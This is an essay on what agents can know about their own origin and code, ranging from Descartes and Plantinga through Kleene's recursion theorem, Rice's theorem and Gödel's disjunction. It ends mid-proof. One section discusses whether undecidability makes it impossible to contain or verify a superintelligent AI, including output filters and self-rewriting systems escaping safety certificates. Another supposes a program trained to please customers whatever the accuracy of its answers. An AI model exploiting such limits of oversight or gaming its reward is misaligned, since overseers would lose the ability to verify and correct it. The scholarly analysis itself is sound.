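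One response is to give up the first claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* discusses "slow switching", in which someone moves between two such environments. If Oscar moved to Twin Earth without knowing it, his word "water" would gradually come to refer to the local liquid, and it is hard to see how he could notice the change by introspection. Externalists answer that he could still report his thoughts correctly, because whatever changes the content of "water is wet" also changes that of "I think that water is wet".

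Tyler Burge attacked the second claim by arguing that a community could wrongly believe that water exists and still have the concept of water, for example because its chemists had a theory about H₂O. Oscar's thought would then imply at most that either water exists or he or others in his community theorise about H₂O. Even this weaker implication may not follow from concepts alone, because Burge relies on the actual existence of water to identify Oscar's thought.

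A few philosophers have rejected the third claim and accepted that Oscar can learn about his surroundings in this way. Sarah Sawyer defended this position in 1998 and later said it seemed to give an implausibly quick answer to the sceptic.

Martin Davies and Crispin Wright questioned the inference itself. A good reason for believing a premise is not always a good reason for believing what follows from it. If Oscar was entitled to take his thought about water at face value only because he already had reason to believe that water exists, deducing that it exists gives him no new reason to believe it. McKinsey defended his argument against them in *Transmission of Warrant and Closure of Apriority* (McKinsey 2003).

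Even if introspection gives an agent knowledge of history, it gives very little knowledge of the agent's own origin. The invoice program might conclude from its thoughts about invoices that someone once dealt with an invoice. It could not conclude from this who built it, when, or whether an engineer or an automated search produced its code.

### Origins that would make reasoning unreliable

In the first of his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes considered people who would rather deny that a powerful God made them than doubt everything else. They might suppose that fate, chance or a long chain of causes produced them. Descartes replied that the less powerful whatever produced him was, the more likely it was that he was so imperfect that he was always deceived.

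Descartes was right that an agent's origin bears on how far it should trust itself, but its maker's power seems the wrong thing to measure. A powerful maker may want to deceive its creation, and a weak one may make something accurate by trying many versions and keeping those that pass a good test.

In 1993 Alvin Plantinga used the same idea against *naturalism*, the view that there is no God or anything like God. Let N be naturalism, E the claim that our faculties arose by evolution, and R the claim that they are reliable. Plantinga argues:

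1. P(R | N & E), the probability that our faculties are reliable given naturalism and evolution, is low or impossible to estimate.
2. Someone who accepts N and E and sees this has a reason to give up believing R.
3. That reason extends to everything their faculties have led them to believe, including N and E.
4. So they cannot rationally accept both N and E.

Plantinga supports the first premise by pointing out that natural selection rewards useful behaviour, whether or not the beliefs behind it are true. In his example, a prehistoric man called Paul wants to pet a tiger but believes the best way to pet it is to run away from it, so he survives as well as someone who fears tigers. Plantinga also calculates that if each of a thousand independent beliefs has an even chance of being true, the probability that at least three quarters of them are true is less than 10⁻⁵⁸.

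Paul's odd beliefs save him from tigers, but he also has to find water, avoid cliffs and recognise his children. A mechanism that produced a false belief with the right practical result every time would be strange. Beliefs are also not independent, since the same eyes and memory produce thousands of them. Plantinga replies that, on naturalism, a belief may influence behaviour only through its physical properties and not through its content. But this reply depends on a theory of what gives beliefs their content. If the things that usually cause beliefs also help to fix what the beliefs are about, as Davidson held, then ordinary beliefs cannot be mostly false, and the first premise is doubtful.

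Critics of the second premise point out that naturalists know more than N and E, for instance that people generally find their keys and land aircraft safely. Plantinga compares naturalists to someone who has taken a drug that destroys most people's ability to reason. This person cannot restore their confidence by thinking it over and finding that their reasoning seems fine.

Even if all its premises are true, Plantinga's argument only limits what people can rationally believe. It doesn't show that naturalism or evolution is false. Similarly, nobody can sensibly believe "It is raining and I don't believe it", but it is often true of people indoors who haven't noticed the rain. A firm could train a program by rewarding answers that please customers, whether or not they are accurate. A program that discovered this would have reason to distrust its conclusions, perhaps including the one about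 its training, but the firm would still have trained it that way.

### Boltzmann brains

Some cosmological theories predict *Boltzmann brains*, which are conscious observers that form by a random fluctuation of matter, rather than by evolution or training, and have false memories. Such a fluctuation is extraordinarily improbable, but it will happen repeatedly in a universe that lasts long enough.

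Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, makes a rough estimate of how many Boltzmann brains two imaginary universes would contain. The probability of a fluctuation that lowers entropy (roughly, disorder) by ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), and for a minimal brain ΔS is about 10⁶⁶. A universe the size of our observable one that lasted 10¹⁸ seconds, about as long as ours has so far, would almost certainly contain no Boltzmann brains. If it lasted e^(10¹²²) seconds, it would contain roughly e^(10¹²²) of them and, by a generous estimate, at most 10¹²⁴ ordinary observers. Carroll thinks the leading cosmological model arguably permits a universe of the longer-lived kind, although he denies that the model's constant vacuum energy is enough by itself to produce the brains.

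According to Elga's *Bracketing and Boltzmann Brains* (2024), some physical theories imply that the vast majority of beings with exactly your experiences and apparent memories are Boltzmann brains. If you accept such a theory, it seems you should think you are probably one too. But a Boltzmann brain's memories of telescopes and physics lessons are accidents, so it has no good reason to accept the theory. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable* because they cannot be both true and justifiably believed, and he recommends rejecting them for that reason.

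An externalist about evidence can resist the step from "most beings like me are Boltzmann brains" to "I am probably one" by saying that a person who has really looked through a telescope has evidence that a Boltzmann brain lacks, even if their experiences feel the same. An internalist will say that the two have the same evidence, so the proportions should guide their beliefs.

Elga has also questioned the instability. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (2025) compares the problem to a case of unreliable vision, where a similar threat of instability disappears in a simple Bayesian model. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose you have taken a pill from one of ten bottles, chosen at random, and one bottle contains a drug that makes people see a random one of the ten labels. You look at your bottle and seem to read that drug's name. If you took the drug, your reading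 is worthless, so it may seem that you have no reason to believe you took it. But suppose an undrugged person would misread another label as that name only once in a thousand times. The odds that you took the drug are then

(0.1 / 0.9) × (0.1 / 0.001) ≈ 11 to 1,

or about 92%. This confidence does not collapse when you remember that the drug affects your reading, because the calculation has already allowed for that.

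*Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay* (Page, 2017) agrees that the theories are unstable but argues that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can rule them out without appealing to instability. Most random fluctuations would produce confused experiences, so an orderly experience like yours is improbable on a theory where they dominate, and much more probable on one where ordinary observers do. This argument does not help someone who sets aside the confused observers and compares only those with exactly their own experiences, and Carroll thinks the real problem lies there.

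In *The Boltzmann Brains Puzzle*, Avni (2023) goes further and argues that it may be rational to believe that your brain probably formed elsewhere in this way. *Realism about the external world* (2026) still leaves open what probability, if any, people should give to being a Boltzmann brain.

Whoever is right, instability alone cannot show that an observer has an ordinary origin. In a universe full of Boltzmann brains, some would last long enough to follow Carroll's argument and reject the theory, and all of those would be wrong about where they came from.

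### The simulation argument

In 2003 Nick Bostrom used a similar count of observers to ask whether we live in a computer simulation. He argued that at least one of these three claims is true:

- Almost no civilisations at our stage survive to become *posthuman*, meaning technologically mature enough to run detailed simulations of their ancestors.
- Almost no posthuman civilisations choose to run many such simulations.
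- We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

Let f be the fraction of civilisations that become posthuman and N the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. If a simulation contains about as many people as a real history, the simulated fraction of all people with experiences like ours is

fN / (fN + 1).

If one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman (f = 0.01) and each of those runs a million simulations (N = 1,000,000), fN is 10,000 and about 99.99% of such people are simulated. The simulated share is small only if f or N is small enough to keep fN small, which is why Bostrom offers the first two possibilities.

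The simulation argument assumes that a suitable program could be conscious, and that people should match their confidence that they are simulated to the fraction of people like them who are. The second assumption is the same disputed step as in the case of Boltzmann brains. The argument also relies on evidence about how much computing power a mature civilisation could have, so it does not rest on reflection alone. One might object that if we are simulated, our evidence about computers may not apply outside the simulation. A defender can answer that we would then be simulated anyway.

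Bostrom did not conclude that we are in a simulation, since the first or second possibility might be true instead. Even if the third is true, his argument does not show who runs the simulation, when it began or what it is for.

An artificial agent can use the same reasoning to learn something about its surroundings without learning anything about its maker. Suppose the firm runs 999 copies of the invoice program on invented invoices for every copy that handles real ones. A copy that knows this and has no other evidence should be 99.9% confident that its invoices are invented. This doesn't help it work out who wrote its code, since the same engineer may have written the code for all 1,000 copies.

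### Testing a faculty with itself

An agent worried about its origin might try to settle the matter by testing whether its faculties work. In 1986 William Alston examined arguments of this kind, in which someone lists many occasions when their senses were accurate and concludes that their senses are reliable. The person used their senses to learn each premise, a problem Alston called *epistemic circularity*. This differs from ordinary circularity, in which the conclusion is among the premises. Alston thought such an argument could still justify its conclusion if the senses are in fact reliable, though a believer in crystal balls could construct a similar argument by using the ball to confirm its own predictions.

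Descartes faced a version of this problem when he tried to show that a God who does not deceive had made him and had therefore given him reliable faculties. But Antoine Arnauld pointed out at the time that Descartes had to rely on those faculties to prove that God exists.

In a case Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, Roxanne trusts her car's fuel gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever it reads "full", she concludes both that it reads "full" and that the tank is full. After many readings, she notes that the gauge has been right every time and infers that it is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Vogel used this reasoning, known as *bootstrapping*, to criticise reliabilism, since a reliabilist seems to have to say that Roxanne gains knowledge at each step if the gauge happens to be accurate.

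Roxanne's test could not have failed. A broken gauge would also have agreed with itself, so the agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule and should not change her confidence in the gauge. The same is true if the invoice program recalculates old invoices using the tax table it used the first time. But if agents may not trust a source until they independently know that it is reliable, they have to learn this from another source, whose reliability they must establish first, so at some point they have to trust a faculty they have not checked.

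Some self-tests are more useful because they can fail. If the program calculates a total in two different ways and the answers disagree, it knows that something is wrong. Suppose a sound program passes this test 95% of the time and a faulty one passes 30% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that the program is sound by about three. The program still has to trust its ability to compare the two totals. (Proving one's own soundness, as opposed to finding evidence of it, faces separate formal limits.)

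### Learning that one's making caused a belief

Philosophers also disagree about what an agent should do when it finds out that the way it was made caused one of its beliefs. For example, the invoice program might learn that it treats a certain expense as deductible because of how the firm trained it, and that different training would have led it to treat the expense as taxable.

Roger White argued in 2010 that a discovery like this does little by itself to undermine a belief. All beliefs have causes, even well-supported beliefs. If the program had good reasons for its view of the expense, they are still good reasons after it learns why it finds them convincing. When such a discovery does seem troubling, White thinks the cause is usually something else, such as learning that equally capable people disagree.

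Elga took a less reassuring view in a 2008 paper on being lucky to be rational. He argued that finding good evidence by luck is no cause for worry, since the evidence is still good. Luck in weighing evidence is more troubling, because someone with bad judgment would also feel that their judgment was good.

Suppose the firm tossed a coin to decide which of two training methods to use, and only one of them produces sound judgments about expenses. If the program may rely on its judgment about this expense, it can conclude that it is sound and that the coin picked the good method. But a badly trained program would reason the same way, so if every program trained after such a coin toss reasoned like this, about half would be confident and wrong. If the program has to set that judgment aside, it should put its chance of being sound at 50%.

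Setting the judgment aside seems right here because the coin toss casts doubt on only that judgment. But if the program had to set aside everything influenced by how it was made, it would have nothing left with which to estimate its reliability. The program can do better by looking for evidence that does not depend on the doubtful judgment, such as whether the tax office accepted the deduction last year.

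## What an agent can learn from its own source code

The invoice program can also look for evidence about itself in its source code. In *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the computer scientist John Case rejects the usual reason many people suspect that no program could have a complete description of itself. The reasoning is that a machine containing a complete model of itself would need a model of that model inside it, then a model of the model of the model, and so on without end. No machine has infinitely many parts, so it seems that no machine can contain a complete model of itself.

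A program can store a description of part of itself and work out the rest, so the argument is wrong to assume that the machine has to store the whole description.

### A program that prints its own text

Here is a program in Python, a common programming language. When someone runs it, it prints exactly these three lines:

```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a))\nprint(a)'
print("a =", repr(a))
print(a)
```

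Line 1 stores the text of the program's other two lines under the name a, with \n marking the line break between them. Line 2 prints "a =" and then the stored text inside quotation marks, which the instruction repr supplies. This reproduces line 1. Line 3 prints the stored text without quotation marks and with a real line break, which reproduces lines 2 and 3.

The regress never starts because the stored text describes only lines 2 and 3. The program recovers line 1 by using the same text again in quotation marks. With a few more instructions, it could count its own letters or search itself for a wrong tax rate instead of printing the result.

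Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that a program can put its own text to any use that a program can make of a text. Write φ_p(y, x) for the output of program number p on the inputs y and x. Kleene's *recursion theorem* states that for every program p there is a program e such that, for every input x,

φ_e(x) = φ_p(e, x).

Here p is a task that uses a program's number, such as counting the letters in the program, and e performs that task with its own number.

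To prove the theorem, let s(q) be the number of the program that we get by taking a two-input program q and filling in q's own number as the first input. Then φ_{s(q)}(x) = φ_q(q, x). Finding s(q) is only a matter of editing text, so a program can do it. Now, for any p, write a program q that takes inputs y and x, works out s(y), and runs p on s(y) and x. Let e be s(q). Then

φ_e(x) = φ_q(q, x) = φ_p(s(q), x) = φ_p(e, x).

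In the Python example, q corresponds to lines 2 and 3, and s corresponds to putting the quoted text in front of them. Case notes that self-copying is cheap in any natural programming system. The time e needs grows only in proportion to the length of p plus the time that p takes. (Some artificial programming systems can compute everything computable and still lack the theorem.)

In the late 1940s John von Neumann used the same idea to design a machine that builds copies of itself. *The Recursion Theorem*, a set of university course notes, explains that this had seemed impossible because a machine should have to be more complicated than anything it makes. Von Neumann gave his machine a coded description of its working parts, which it uses twice. A constructor first follows the description to build new parts. A copier then duplicates the description without interpreting it and attaches the duplicate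 to the new machine.

An engineer would have to build the first self-reproducing machine, but its thousandth descendant would carry the same description of itself, so neither could learn from that description how it came to exist.

Case treats the recursion theorem as a model of self-knowledge. He imagines a robot with a transparent front, facing a mirror and a writing board. The robot copies its mechanism from the mirror onto the board, correcting for the reversal, and can then use the copy in any calculation. *Machine Self-Reference*, a short statement of the same view, emphasises that the copy is outside the robot, so the robot need not contain an endless series of models. Case also proves that some program outputs 1 when given its own number and 0 for every other input. The invoice program could use this method to pick out its own code from a folder of files.

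He calls this low-level self-knowledge and contrasts it with general descriptions of behaviour, such as a person's "I'm grumpy, upon arising, 85% of the time." A machine might prove such a description from its low-level model and a powerful, correct mathematical theory, but having its source code does not guarantee that it can find the proof.

### Taking the text to be about oneself

Suppose the invoice program finds two versions of an invoice checker in its directory and is running on one of them. Even if it reads both files and understands every line, it may not know which is its own, and studying their contents further will not help.

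*So You Think You Exist?* (Ismael and Pollock, 2006) retells the philosopher John Perry's story of a person in this position. Rudolph Lingens wakes up in the Stanford Library with amnesia and happens on a biography of Rudolph Lingens. It is complete, and even describes how Lingens once woke up in that library with no memory. He reads it with sympathy for its subject and never suspects that he is that person. More facts about Lingens would not have helped him, because he lacks the belief "I am Rudolph Lingens". Ismael and Pollock compare him to someone lost in a city with a map that has no red dot to mark where they are.

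Ismael and Pollock think a designer could solve the problem in a small, predictable environment by giving a robot a description of itself, such as "the first type 17 robot constructed". Elsewhere this solution is fragile, because the robot would judge where everything is relative to whatever fitted the description. If it discovered that nothing did, it would lose its reason for believing all those judgments. So a robot that has to cope with unfamiliar surroundings needs a symbol that refers to it simply because it is the one using the symbol, as "I" does for people.

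Referring to itself by a description would also hinder an agent investigating its origin. If the invoice program referred to itself only as "the program that this firm built in March", it could not seriously ask whether the firm had built it in March. It needs a way to refer to itself that would still work if everything in the text file were false.

Such a symbol doesn't identify which file is the program's own. Ismael and Pollock imagine an agent that sees a room through fixed cameras and controls robot hands on small carts. It can identify its own hands by comparing the movements it senses itself making with the movements it sees. The invoice program could similarly write a random number into its working memory, find the running process that holds that number, and ask the operating system which file the process came from. This method would rely on the operating system's records.

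A program built by Kleene's method doesn't have to search, because its construction guarantees that the text it produces is its own. But Case's program that outputs 1 for its own number does nothing else with that fact. The output works as the belief "that is me" only if it affects what the program does. For example, if the invoice program finds a wrong tax rate in the text, it should stop relying on the totals it calculated with that rate.

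Ismael and Pollock also explain "I" by its role in an agent's goals and actions. They argue that "I" would play this role whether or not it referred to anything, and that in a robot it probably would not refer to anything. One can accept the explanation without accepting the conclusion, because if a symbol reliably guides one running program, that program is an obvious candidate for what the symbol refers to.

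Even a program that correctly takes a text to be its own may not know which copy of the program it is, because copies with different origins can have the same text. (In epistemic logic, knowing one's own code is a stronger condition than having the text, and Alexander built a machine that meets it at the price of not knowing its own factivity.)

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that has its own source code, and knows the code is its own, may still be unable to work out what it will do. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and input, whether the program will stop or run forever. *Self reference*, an online encyclopedia entry, goes too far when it concludes from this problem that a computer can never manage "reasoning about itself".

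Suppose someone had a procedure, halts(p, x), that always correctly answered "yes" if program p stops on input x and "no" if it does not. By the recursion theorem, we could write a program e that does the following with any input x:

1. Obtain its own number, e.
2. Run halts(e, x).
3. If the answer is "yes", loop forever. If the answer is "no", stop.

If the procedure returns "yes", e never stops, and if it returns "no", e stops at once. Both answers are wrong, so no such procedure can exist. The proof works only because e can obtain its own complete text, so it can hardly show that complete self-description is impossible.

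In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about a program's behaviour. Rice's theorem states that for any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as approving at least one invoice, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. If such a procedure existed, one could write a program that obtains its own number and runs the procedure on it. If the procedure classifies the program as having the property, the program then behaves like a chosen program that lacks it. Otherwise, it behaves like a chosen program that has the property, so the procedure is wrong about this program in either case.

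The theorem covers only what a program does, not how its text is written. For example, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) notes in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that it is easy to decide whether a machine's description has at most 100 states.

Both theorems rule out only a single method that works for every program, and some answers about one program are easy to prove. Consider this short invoice checker:

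```
def check(tax_number, amount):
    if tax_number == "":
        return "reject"
    if amount > 10000:
        return "refer"
    return "approve"
```

The invoice-approval code has no loops and makes at most two tests, so it always stops. It can reach "approve" only if the first test has found a tax number, so it never approves an invoice without one. This is the kind of fact about behaviour that Rice's theorem concerns, and a program containing this code could read it and prove that fact about itself.

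Other programs are much harder. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions about 40 five-state Turing machines that people believed would run forever, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining which five-state machines stop. It did this without a universal method, using different arguments for different machines.

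A program may also be unable to prove a true fact about its own behaviour because its reasoning is too weak. Suppose a program searches through all the proofs of a consistent formal system for a proof of 0 = 1. It will never find one, so it will run forever. If the system contains elementary arithmetic, then by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove that the program runs forever, though a stronger system can.

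### A program with a deadline

The halting problem sets no time limit on the procedure, but a real program usually has a deadline. Suppose the invoice program must answer "approve" or "reject" within ten seconds, and outputs "reject" if it runs out of time. Its maker gives it a predictor, which takes a program's text and an invoice and outputs the program's answer. An engineer then rewrites the invoice program so that it obtains its own text, runs the predictor on that text and the current invoice, and outputs the opposite of the predictor's answer.

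If obtaining the text and reversing the answer take a tenth of a second, the predictor has 9.9 seconds, and any answer it gives in that time will be wrong. If the predictor takes longer, the program outputs "reject" at the deadline. The predictor might correctly output "reject" after twelve seconds, but by then the program has already answered.

If the deadline is T and the extra work takes time c, the predictor must either be wrong about this program or take longer than T − c. Case's result that self-copying adds little overhead means c can be small. Running everything on a faster computer doesn't remove the problem, because the program can use the extra speed too. An outside observer with more time can run a copy of the program and see what it does.

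The *time hierarchy theorem*, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns first proved in 1965, depends on the same reversal. In its usual modern form, if t₁(n) log t₁(n) grows more slowly than t₂(n), some yes-or-no problem can be solved within t₂(n) steps but not within t₁(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and t₂ is a reasonable time limit. The proof uses a program that takes another program's text as input, runs that other program on the same text for a limited time and outputs the opposite of its answer. Every program that finishes within t₁(n) steps therefore gives a different answer from this one on at least one input. The logarithm accounts for the extra steps needed to simulate one machine on another.

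So no general method can predict every program's output much faster than by running the program. Particular programs can still have shortcuts. If a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time, anyone who knows the formula n(n + 1)/2 can predict the total with one multiplication and one division. Likewise, the short invoice checker can predict that it will reject the next invoice that lacks a tax number, however many invoices it has to process first.

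Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, use the reversal to argue that free will involves something uncomputable, outside known physics, that machines may be unable to simulate. They suppose that an algorithm A predicts whether any agent will choose 0 or 1, and describe an agent R that runs A and does the opposite, so A cannot correctly predict R. But R is just a program that consists of A and an instruction to reverse its answer. If A runs forever when applied to R, R does too. An ordinary computer could run R, so defeating a predictor this way is not evidence of anything beyond physics.

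### Two preprints on prediction

Two recent preprints claim to find further limits on prediction. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, in which small errors in measuring a system's present state grow exponentially. If the errors grow at rate λ, the initial error is ε, the largest acceptable error is δ and C is a constant, predictions are useful only up to about the time

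T = (1/λ) log(δ / Cε).

This is a standard result. Ganguly's new claim is that an agent cannot compute its own longest reliable prediction time for arbitrary chaotic environments.

In some chaotic environments, an agent can calculate how long its predictions will stay accurate enough to use. Suppose a system doubles a number between 0 and 1 at each step and keeps only the fractional part. A small error also doubles at each step, so an agent that starts with an error of 1/2²⁰ and can tolerate an error of up to 1/8 can work out that it will reach that limit after 17 steps. Ganguly's claim must therefore be that no method works for arbitrary environments. To prove it, Ganguly would have to show how a method that worked for every environment could be used to solve the halting problem. In the preprint, Ganguly only sketches a proof, stating that the two problems are related without showing how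 a solution to one would solve the other. Ganguly then cites Gödel's second theorem, but an agent that cannot prove its own consistency may still be able to prove how fast an error grows. Ganguly does not claim any new incompleteness results, and the sketch does not establish a new limit on self-prediction.

In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications*, Tom Altman (2026) uses the recursion theorem to argue that P ≠ NP, which would mean that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. He lists machines P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, each with a finite set of possible inputs, and assumes that each machine stops on all of its inputs. For each machine P_i, he defines a set L_i. If the machine accepts at least one input, L_i contains the inputs it rejects. Otherwise, L_i is empty. His central theorem states that no program can compute L_i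 for every i.

But a simple program can do that by running P_i on each of its inputs and writing down the answers. This always finishes, because there are finitely many inputs and Altman assumes that every run stops.

The mistake is combining that assumption with the recursion theorem, which needs a list of all programs, including those that never stop. Applying Altman's construction to the easy program gives a machine that must run itself on all its inputs before it can answer, so it never answers. His assumptions therefore contradict each other. The conclusion also conflicts with the theorem, because every problem in NP can be solved by a long enough search, and even a very slow solution to Altman's combined problem would let us work out every L_i. The preprint adds nothing to what is known about P and NP or about self-prediction.

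### Whether undecidability makes an AI's safety unverifiable

Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to argue that nobody could reliably contain a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. They consider a test that would decide whether any given program will harm humans when run on given data. A program could run a Turing machine T on an input I and then, if T stops, do something harmful. This program does harm exactly when T stops on I, so the test could be used to solve the halting problem. No such test can exist, because the halting problem is unsolvable.

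The proof covers only arbitrary programs, as even *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes, despite its pessimism about confining powerful AI. The theorem is therefore weaker than the claim in *The challenge of controlling a Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, an announcement from IMDEA Networks, one author's institute, which reported that the researchers had shown that controlling a superintelligent AI would not be possible.

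To extend their argument from arbitrary programs to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate every Turing machine on every input, and that it can harm humans. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge disputed this step. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) points out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is predictable, and that engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. It argues that people could build an AI that surpasses humans at every task they routinely face but does not run arbitrary programs. It accepts that such a system might still be hard to predict in practice.

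Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply. They say formal proofs of correctness work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change could not be that restricted.

A machine that can run any program may be unpredictable in many ways, but some facts about its behavior can still be proved. Suppose an invoice program lets customers attach formulas written in a full programming language, and evaluates them in a component that can only return a number. Nobody has a general method for deciding whether a formula will finish. Yet an engineer can prove that no formula will ever send an email, because the component has no instruction for sending one. For a more capable system, the difficulty is to say in advance which outputs are harmful, since even a number can do harm if a hospital uses it as a dose.

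The impossibility result also depends on requiring a perfect filter. Alfonseca and colleagues require a control procedure to let a program run if and only if it will not harm humans. They conclude that, at best, people must accept some small rate of error. But the errors can all be on the side of caution. A filter could block every program that it cannot prove harmless within an hour. It would never let a harmful program through if its proofs were correct and used the right definition of harm. It would also block many harmless programs, perhaps including the most useful ones.

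*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024; published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*) proposes designing systems so that a computation can determine whether they are safe. It suggests starting with components already proved safe, combining them only in ways that preserve safety, and making every system stop after a limited number of steps. An ordinary neural network already does a fixed amount of calculation for each input, so checking all 2^L possible inputs of L bits would in principle settle whether it is safe. But even for 100 bits, or about a dozen characters, a computer checking a billion inputs per second would need about 40 trillion years.

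Melo and colleagues therefore also propose a filter, in which a judge program checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a safe default. They consider the main practical difficulty to be writing a judge that correctly recognises bad outputs. Another difficulty is that a language model that stops after each reply may become part of an agent that calls it endlessly, and a judge that approves every reply may miss harm that results from the whole series. They would add a counter that forces the agent to stop. They are clear that a system whose safety can be decided may still turn out to be unsafe.

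Gumbau Mezquita objects that their approach moves the problem without solving it. Checking one fixed, finite system may be possible in principle, but it can take an infeasible amount of time in the worst case. And Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no procedure can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure, so no general method can certify safety across all possible finite hardware. The worst-case time is a serious practical limit, but Trakhtenbrot's theorem matters less to an engineer who wants to verify one system on its own hardware.

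He answers that an advanced AI would rewrite itself, so a safety certificate for one version might not hold for the next. He represents rewriting as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rewrite leaves its safety status unchanged. He concludes that no algorithm can decide whether the next version of a program known to be safe will also be safe. On his view, only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

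His own example contradicts this conclusion. In it, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and the rule rewrites every program so that it can give an output only for the input 0. Deciding which programs are safe is impossible in general. But if we know that a program is safe, we also know that its next version will not be.

The theorem also applies only to rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, so a designer can try to choose a rule that keeps every safe program safe. For instance, the firm could let the invoice program rewrite everything except an outer layer that rejects any invoice without a tax number. Each new version might handle invoices differently, but none would approve one without a tax number. To rely on this guarantee, the firm would have to make sure that the program cannot alter the outer layer, and that depends on the operating system and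 the hardware as well as on the program's text.

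## Knowing which program one is and knowing that one is never wrong

To know its own code in the logician's sense, a program must know that program number e lists exactly what it knows, and having its own text is not enough for that. Whether a machine can know its own code in this sense depends on whether it also knows that everything it knows is true. Kurt Gödel came close to this result in a 1951 lecture about human minds.

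### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel's lecture concerned three sets of mathematical sentences, which Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, calls T, K and F. T contains the true sentences. K contains those that an idealised human mind could prove with unlimited time, and Koellner assumes that they are all true. F contains the sentences that a particular formal system proves, or equivalently those that a particular Turing machine lists. Gödel argued that at least one of these claims holds:

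- No machine lists exactly the sentences in K, so the mind surpasses every machine.
- Some mathematical truths are beyond any proof that the human mind could find.

Suppose some machine lists exactly K. It lists only truths, so by the first incompleteness theorem it omits at least one. The mind omits that truth too, because its output is the same as the machine's. The mind cannot prove the negation either, since the negation is false. The second claim therefore holds whenever the first fails.

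Gödel called the disjunction a mathematically established fact, and Koellner shows how to derive it from explicit axioms for arithmetic, truth and knowledge. Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he did not claim to have proved it.

Gödel also considered what we could know if we were machines. He thought we could recognise the truth of one sentence after another, but could never know with mathematical certainty that everything we would ever prove was true. We could have at most "empirical certainty" of this, based on many examples. *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?* (Aldini, Fano and Graziani, 2015) quotes the passage at length. The logician Hao Wang recorded Gödel's later remark that if some theorem-proving computer is equivalent to our mathematical intuition, then either we do not know its exact specification or we do not know that it works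 correctly.

In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf raised a similar possibility in *God, the Devil, and Gödel*, a criticism of an argument by J. R. Lucas, that if a person is a Turing machine, they may be unable to know which one.

### Where Lucas and Penrose went wrong

Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorems prove that minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose defended a similar argument in 1989. Lucas's argument applies to any consistent machine that someone claims is equivalent to a human mathematician. By Gödel's second theorem, the machine cannot prove its own consistency. Lucas held that the mathematician can see that it is consistent, and so can do something the machine cannot.

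The argument works only if the mathematician knows that the machine is consistent, which may be very hard to find out. Koellner's example is a machine that lists the consequences of Peano arithmetic together with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the hypothesis is true, the machine is consistent. If it is false, Peano arithmetic can refute it, so the machine contradicts itself. Knowing whether the machine is consistent therefore requires knowing whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

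Lucas and Penrose could reply that an idealised mind would settle the hypothesis eventually. But to defeat every machine this way, the mind would have to know, for every formal system, whether it is consistent. No program can do that, so anyone who grants the mind this ability has already assumed that it is not a machine.

Koellner, following the logician William Reinhardt, separates three claims that are easy to confuse. In the table below, F_e is the set of sentences that program e lists, and a K in front of a formula means the idealised mind knows it. The axioms cover arithmetic, truth and knowledge, and they include the mind's knowledge that whatever it knows is true.

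| Claim | In symbols | Consistent with the axioms? |
|---|---|---|
| The mind is some machine | ∃e (K = F_e) | Yes |
| The mind knows that it is some machine | K∃e (K = F_e) | Yes |
| The mind knows of a particular machine that it is that machine | ∃e K(K = F_e) | No |

The last two claims differ only in the order of two symbols. Similarly, the invoice program could know that one of the forty files in a folder contains its code without knowing which one. Koellner suggests that Lucas and Penrose may have seen an informal argument against the last claim and taken it for an argument against the first.

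Penrose's new argument, from 1994, requires a notion of truth that applies even to sentences about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found the argument invalid in a natural system with such a notion. He also proved that neither half of Gödel's disjunction can be proved or refuted in that system.

*Provability of Consistency* (2026) gives another argument against Lucas and Penrose. It holds that Peano arithmetic can verify the consistency of its actual derivations without proving the sentence that Gödel's second theorem concerns, so the machine never had the supposed blind spot. Koellner's criticism works even if the blind spot is real.

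### Why no machine can know both

Reinhardt proved in the 1980s that the last claim in the table is inconsistent with the axioms. Alexander gives a short version of the proof in *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge*. It starts by assuming that a machine knows basic logic and arithmetic, knows only truths, and knows that program e lists its knowledge.

1. By the diagonal lemma, arithmetic proves φ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∉ W_e for some sentence φ. So φ is true exactly if program e never lists it.
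2. Program e lists the machine's knowledge, so Kφ ↔ ⌜φ⌝ ∈ W_e. Together with step 1, this gives Kφ ↔ ¬φ.
3. The machine is factive, so Kφ → φ.
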